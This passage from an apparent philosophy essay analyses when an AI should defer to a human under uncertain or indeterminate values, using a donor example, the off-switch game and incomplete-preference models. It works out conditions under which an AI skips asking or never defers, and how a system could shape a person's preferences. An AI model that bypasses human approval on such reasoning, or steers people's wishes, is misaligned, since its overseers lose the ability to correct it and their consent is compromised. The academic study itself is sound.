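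He gives a powerful AI different advice. Where the extrapolation shows a lot of spread, it should leave options open and wait for people to decide. On the uncertainty reading, the reason to wait is again the value of information, so waiting helps only if someone will learn something in the meantime. But he speaks of decisions that humanity has not yet made, which suggests that there may be nothing to find out until people make them. Later in the essay he says it is quite unlikely that one grand theory answers the question of what to care about, so we will have to find the answer "by making the decision". If deciding is the only method we have, we can't look up the answer in our extrapolated wishes. This view is close to the last row of the table.

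Keeping options open can require action. If a developer will buy the land this year, a trustee who waits will have only the school left to fund. Giving to the school late will be worth −1 on Idealization 1 and 9 on Idealization 2, which is worse on both than funding it now. To keep both options, he would have to pay for a temporary hold on the land.

Yudkowsky also holds that as spread grows, instructions to act ("do this") should weaken much faster than prohibitions ("don't do that"). Suppose there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

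Averaging alone doesn't produce this asymmetry. If there is an 80% chance that those future selves are right, and encouraging cheesecake does 100 units of good if they are and 1 unit of harm either way, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 1 = 79. An AI that maximized expected value would encourage it. The uncertainty reading can explain the asymmetry in two other ways. Destroying something is often irreversible, while people can take up cheesecake later. An 80% estimate about minds we can't understand may also deserve little trust.

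The indeterminacy reading supports it more directly if we adopt the cautious rule of acting only when the result is better than doing nothing on every sharpening. Under that rule, a gift needs the approval of both idealized Anas, so either one can block it. But the same wish can be phrased as a request or as a warning. The facts-first Ana's main concern is "Don't let the land be lost", and the only way to respect it is to fund the reserve. The other Ana could say "Don't turn the children away". Both are warnings, and the money can't satisfy both in full.

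Yudkowsky's last piece of advice is that when spread and muddle grow too great, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way instead of guessing. On the uncertainty reading, refusing to guess can be a mistake. A trustee who can learn nothing more and can't delay should fund the gift with the higher expected value, even if it is only slightly higher. Refusing makes sense if somebody else knows more, or if so much spread is a sign that the extrapolation has gone wrong, which seems to be what he has in mind. On the indeterminacy reading, there is no answer to guess. Calling a programmer would help only if she stopped the machine or repaired it. If she answered the question, her own preferences would decide it, and Yudkowsky insists that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

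Later in the essay, he removes the rules about coherence and influence from the AI's starting procedure and treats them instead as features of a world that people might choose to live in. He worries that a procedure requiring so much agreement before it acts might also be too hard to improve.

### A machine with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a well-known argument that an AI unsure of its user's preferences has reason to let her overrule it. In its model, a robot can take some action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

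Neth explains the argument with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, thinks an expensive hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice refuses in the 40% of cases where she would dislike the hotel, and in the other 60% it is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses according to her preferences, asking is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

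Suppose a machine manages Ana's money and can fund the reserve, do nothing, or propose the reserve and let her approve or refuse. On the uncertainty reading at even odds, funding it is worth 5 and doing nothing is worth 1. If Ana's answer reflects the correct idealization, proposing it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the machine should ask. Asking her which of the two gifts she wants would be better still, with a value of 10.

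Now suppose her preferences are unsettled and she approves with probability *c*. Proposing the reserve is worth 10*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 9*c* on Idealization 1, and 1 − *c* on Idealization 2. If *c* is one half, these values are 5.5 and 0.5. Funding the reserve outright is better on Idealization 1, and doing nothing is better on Idealization 2, so Caprice forbids proposing it.

Ana's answer is the same on both sharpenings, so if she says yes, she has followed her preferences on only one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't consider this case, because they assume that she acts at least roughly in line with a utility function, but they do consider one with the same structure. If the off switch goes off at random, the robot never does better by leaving it enabled than by taking the better of acting and switching off. When Ana's values are unsettled and her decision has no authority of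 its own, her answer is no better than a random one. Maximality still permits the machine to ask, but it also permits a coin toss between funding the reserve and doing nothing, which is worth exactly as much as asking when she is equally likely to approve or refuse. Permission to ask is much weaker than the reason to defer that the original argument was meant to provide.

Extrapolated values cause trouble for the argument even on the uncertainty reading, because the person at the switch isn't idealized. Neth shows that a small chance of error can make asking the worse choice. Suppose Rob thinks that the hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is sure to match her preference. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it doesn't, Rob does better to book without asking. He would still be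 glad to hear her answer if he could then do as he liked, but deferring binds him to do what she says.

Suppose Ana's answer is wrong with probability *e*. Proposing the reserve is then worth 5.5 − 5*e*, so the machine should fund it without asking if *e* is above 0.1. Ana could easily be wrong that often. A machine that aims at what she would want after years of thought will treat her refusal today as weak evidence, as it would Fred's request for box A. Asking her which gift she wants tolerates more error, since it is worth 10(1 − *e*) and beats acting at once if *e* is below 0.5.

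### Letting her say that neither is better

Two recent papers extend the off-switch argument to people with several utility functions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model a machine that learns a person's utility from her choices and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. They prove that deferring is always optimal if she is rational and has a single utility function that the machine is uncertain about. If she has several, they prove only that deferring is never dominated, meaning that no other option is determinately better. Their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), adds the rule that she keeps the status quo when neither option is better.

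Ana's two columns can serve as her two utility functions. If the machine proposes the reserve, she compares (10, 0) with (1, 1) for doing nothing, finds neither option better and refuses. She would refuse the school for the same reason. If it proposes Split, she approves, because Split scores 4 in both columns and doing nothing scores 1. So what happens to her money depends on which option the machine proposes.

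The result for several utility functions is a good deal weaker than the one for a single function, though Benavoli and colleagues describe the two as essentially equivalent. Deferring on the reserve is worth (1, 1) and funding it without asking is worth (10, 0), so neither option is dominated and the machine may choose either. They expect a machine to defer more often to a person with several utility functions, because several are harder to estimate and the machine would be less certain of them. That is plausible, but it relies on ordinary uncertainty and wouldn't apply to a machine that knew both utility functions exactly.

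Benavoli and colleagues' more useful result is about forcing people to choose. Suppose Ana must say which gift is better, and she decides by giving weight *w* to the first column and 1 − *w* to the second. She favours the reserve whenever *w* is above one half. If her weight varies around one half from day to day, she will sometimes pick the reserve and sometimes the school. They prove that even if she is perfectly rational, a machine built to assume she has one utility function will treat her as error-prone. If that machine also has no uncertainty about her utilities, it will never defer to her. The remedy is to let her say that the options are incomparable.

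They add that the data developers use to align current AI systems has this flaw, because annotators generally have to say which of two answers is better. On the gap reading, the data leaves out the answer "neither is better". On the indeterminacy reading, that answer is determinately false, and Ana would need to be able to reply that it isn't settled which is better.

### How the question changes the answer

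Good's theorem assumes that learning more doesn't change a person's preferences. Neth sets aside cases where asking changes them, but notes that these cases might be important because a machine could have an incentive to give people preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction. If so, we can't tell whether a system respects people's agency or has shaped what they want from the fact that it satisfies the preferences they express.

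The trustee has the same power over Ana. If he meets her at the airport with photographs of the land, she may well go through something like Idealization 1. If he invites her to dinner with her old friends and the music teacher, she may go through something like Idealization 2. On the uncertainty reading, steering her works against his own purpose because it makes her answer poorer evidence. If her answer is right only half the time, he is left with the even odds he started with.

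On the indeterminacy reading, his influence can't make her answer less accurate, because there is no correct answer for her to miss. He could make it nearly certain that she will choose the reserve and then truthfully report that she chose it. But if her decision has authority because it is hers, a decision he has arranged surely has less, and other people would find it hard to tell that he had arranged it. He can ask her how she wants to go about deciding, and give her both brochures. She still has to read one first, and the order will affect her, but he can toss a coin so that he doesn't choose it.
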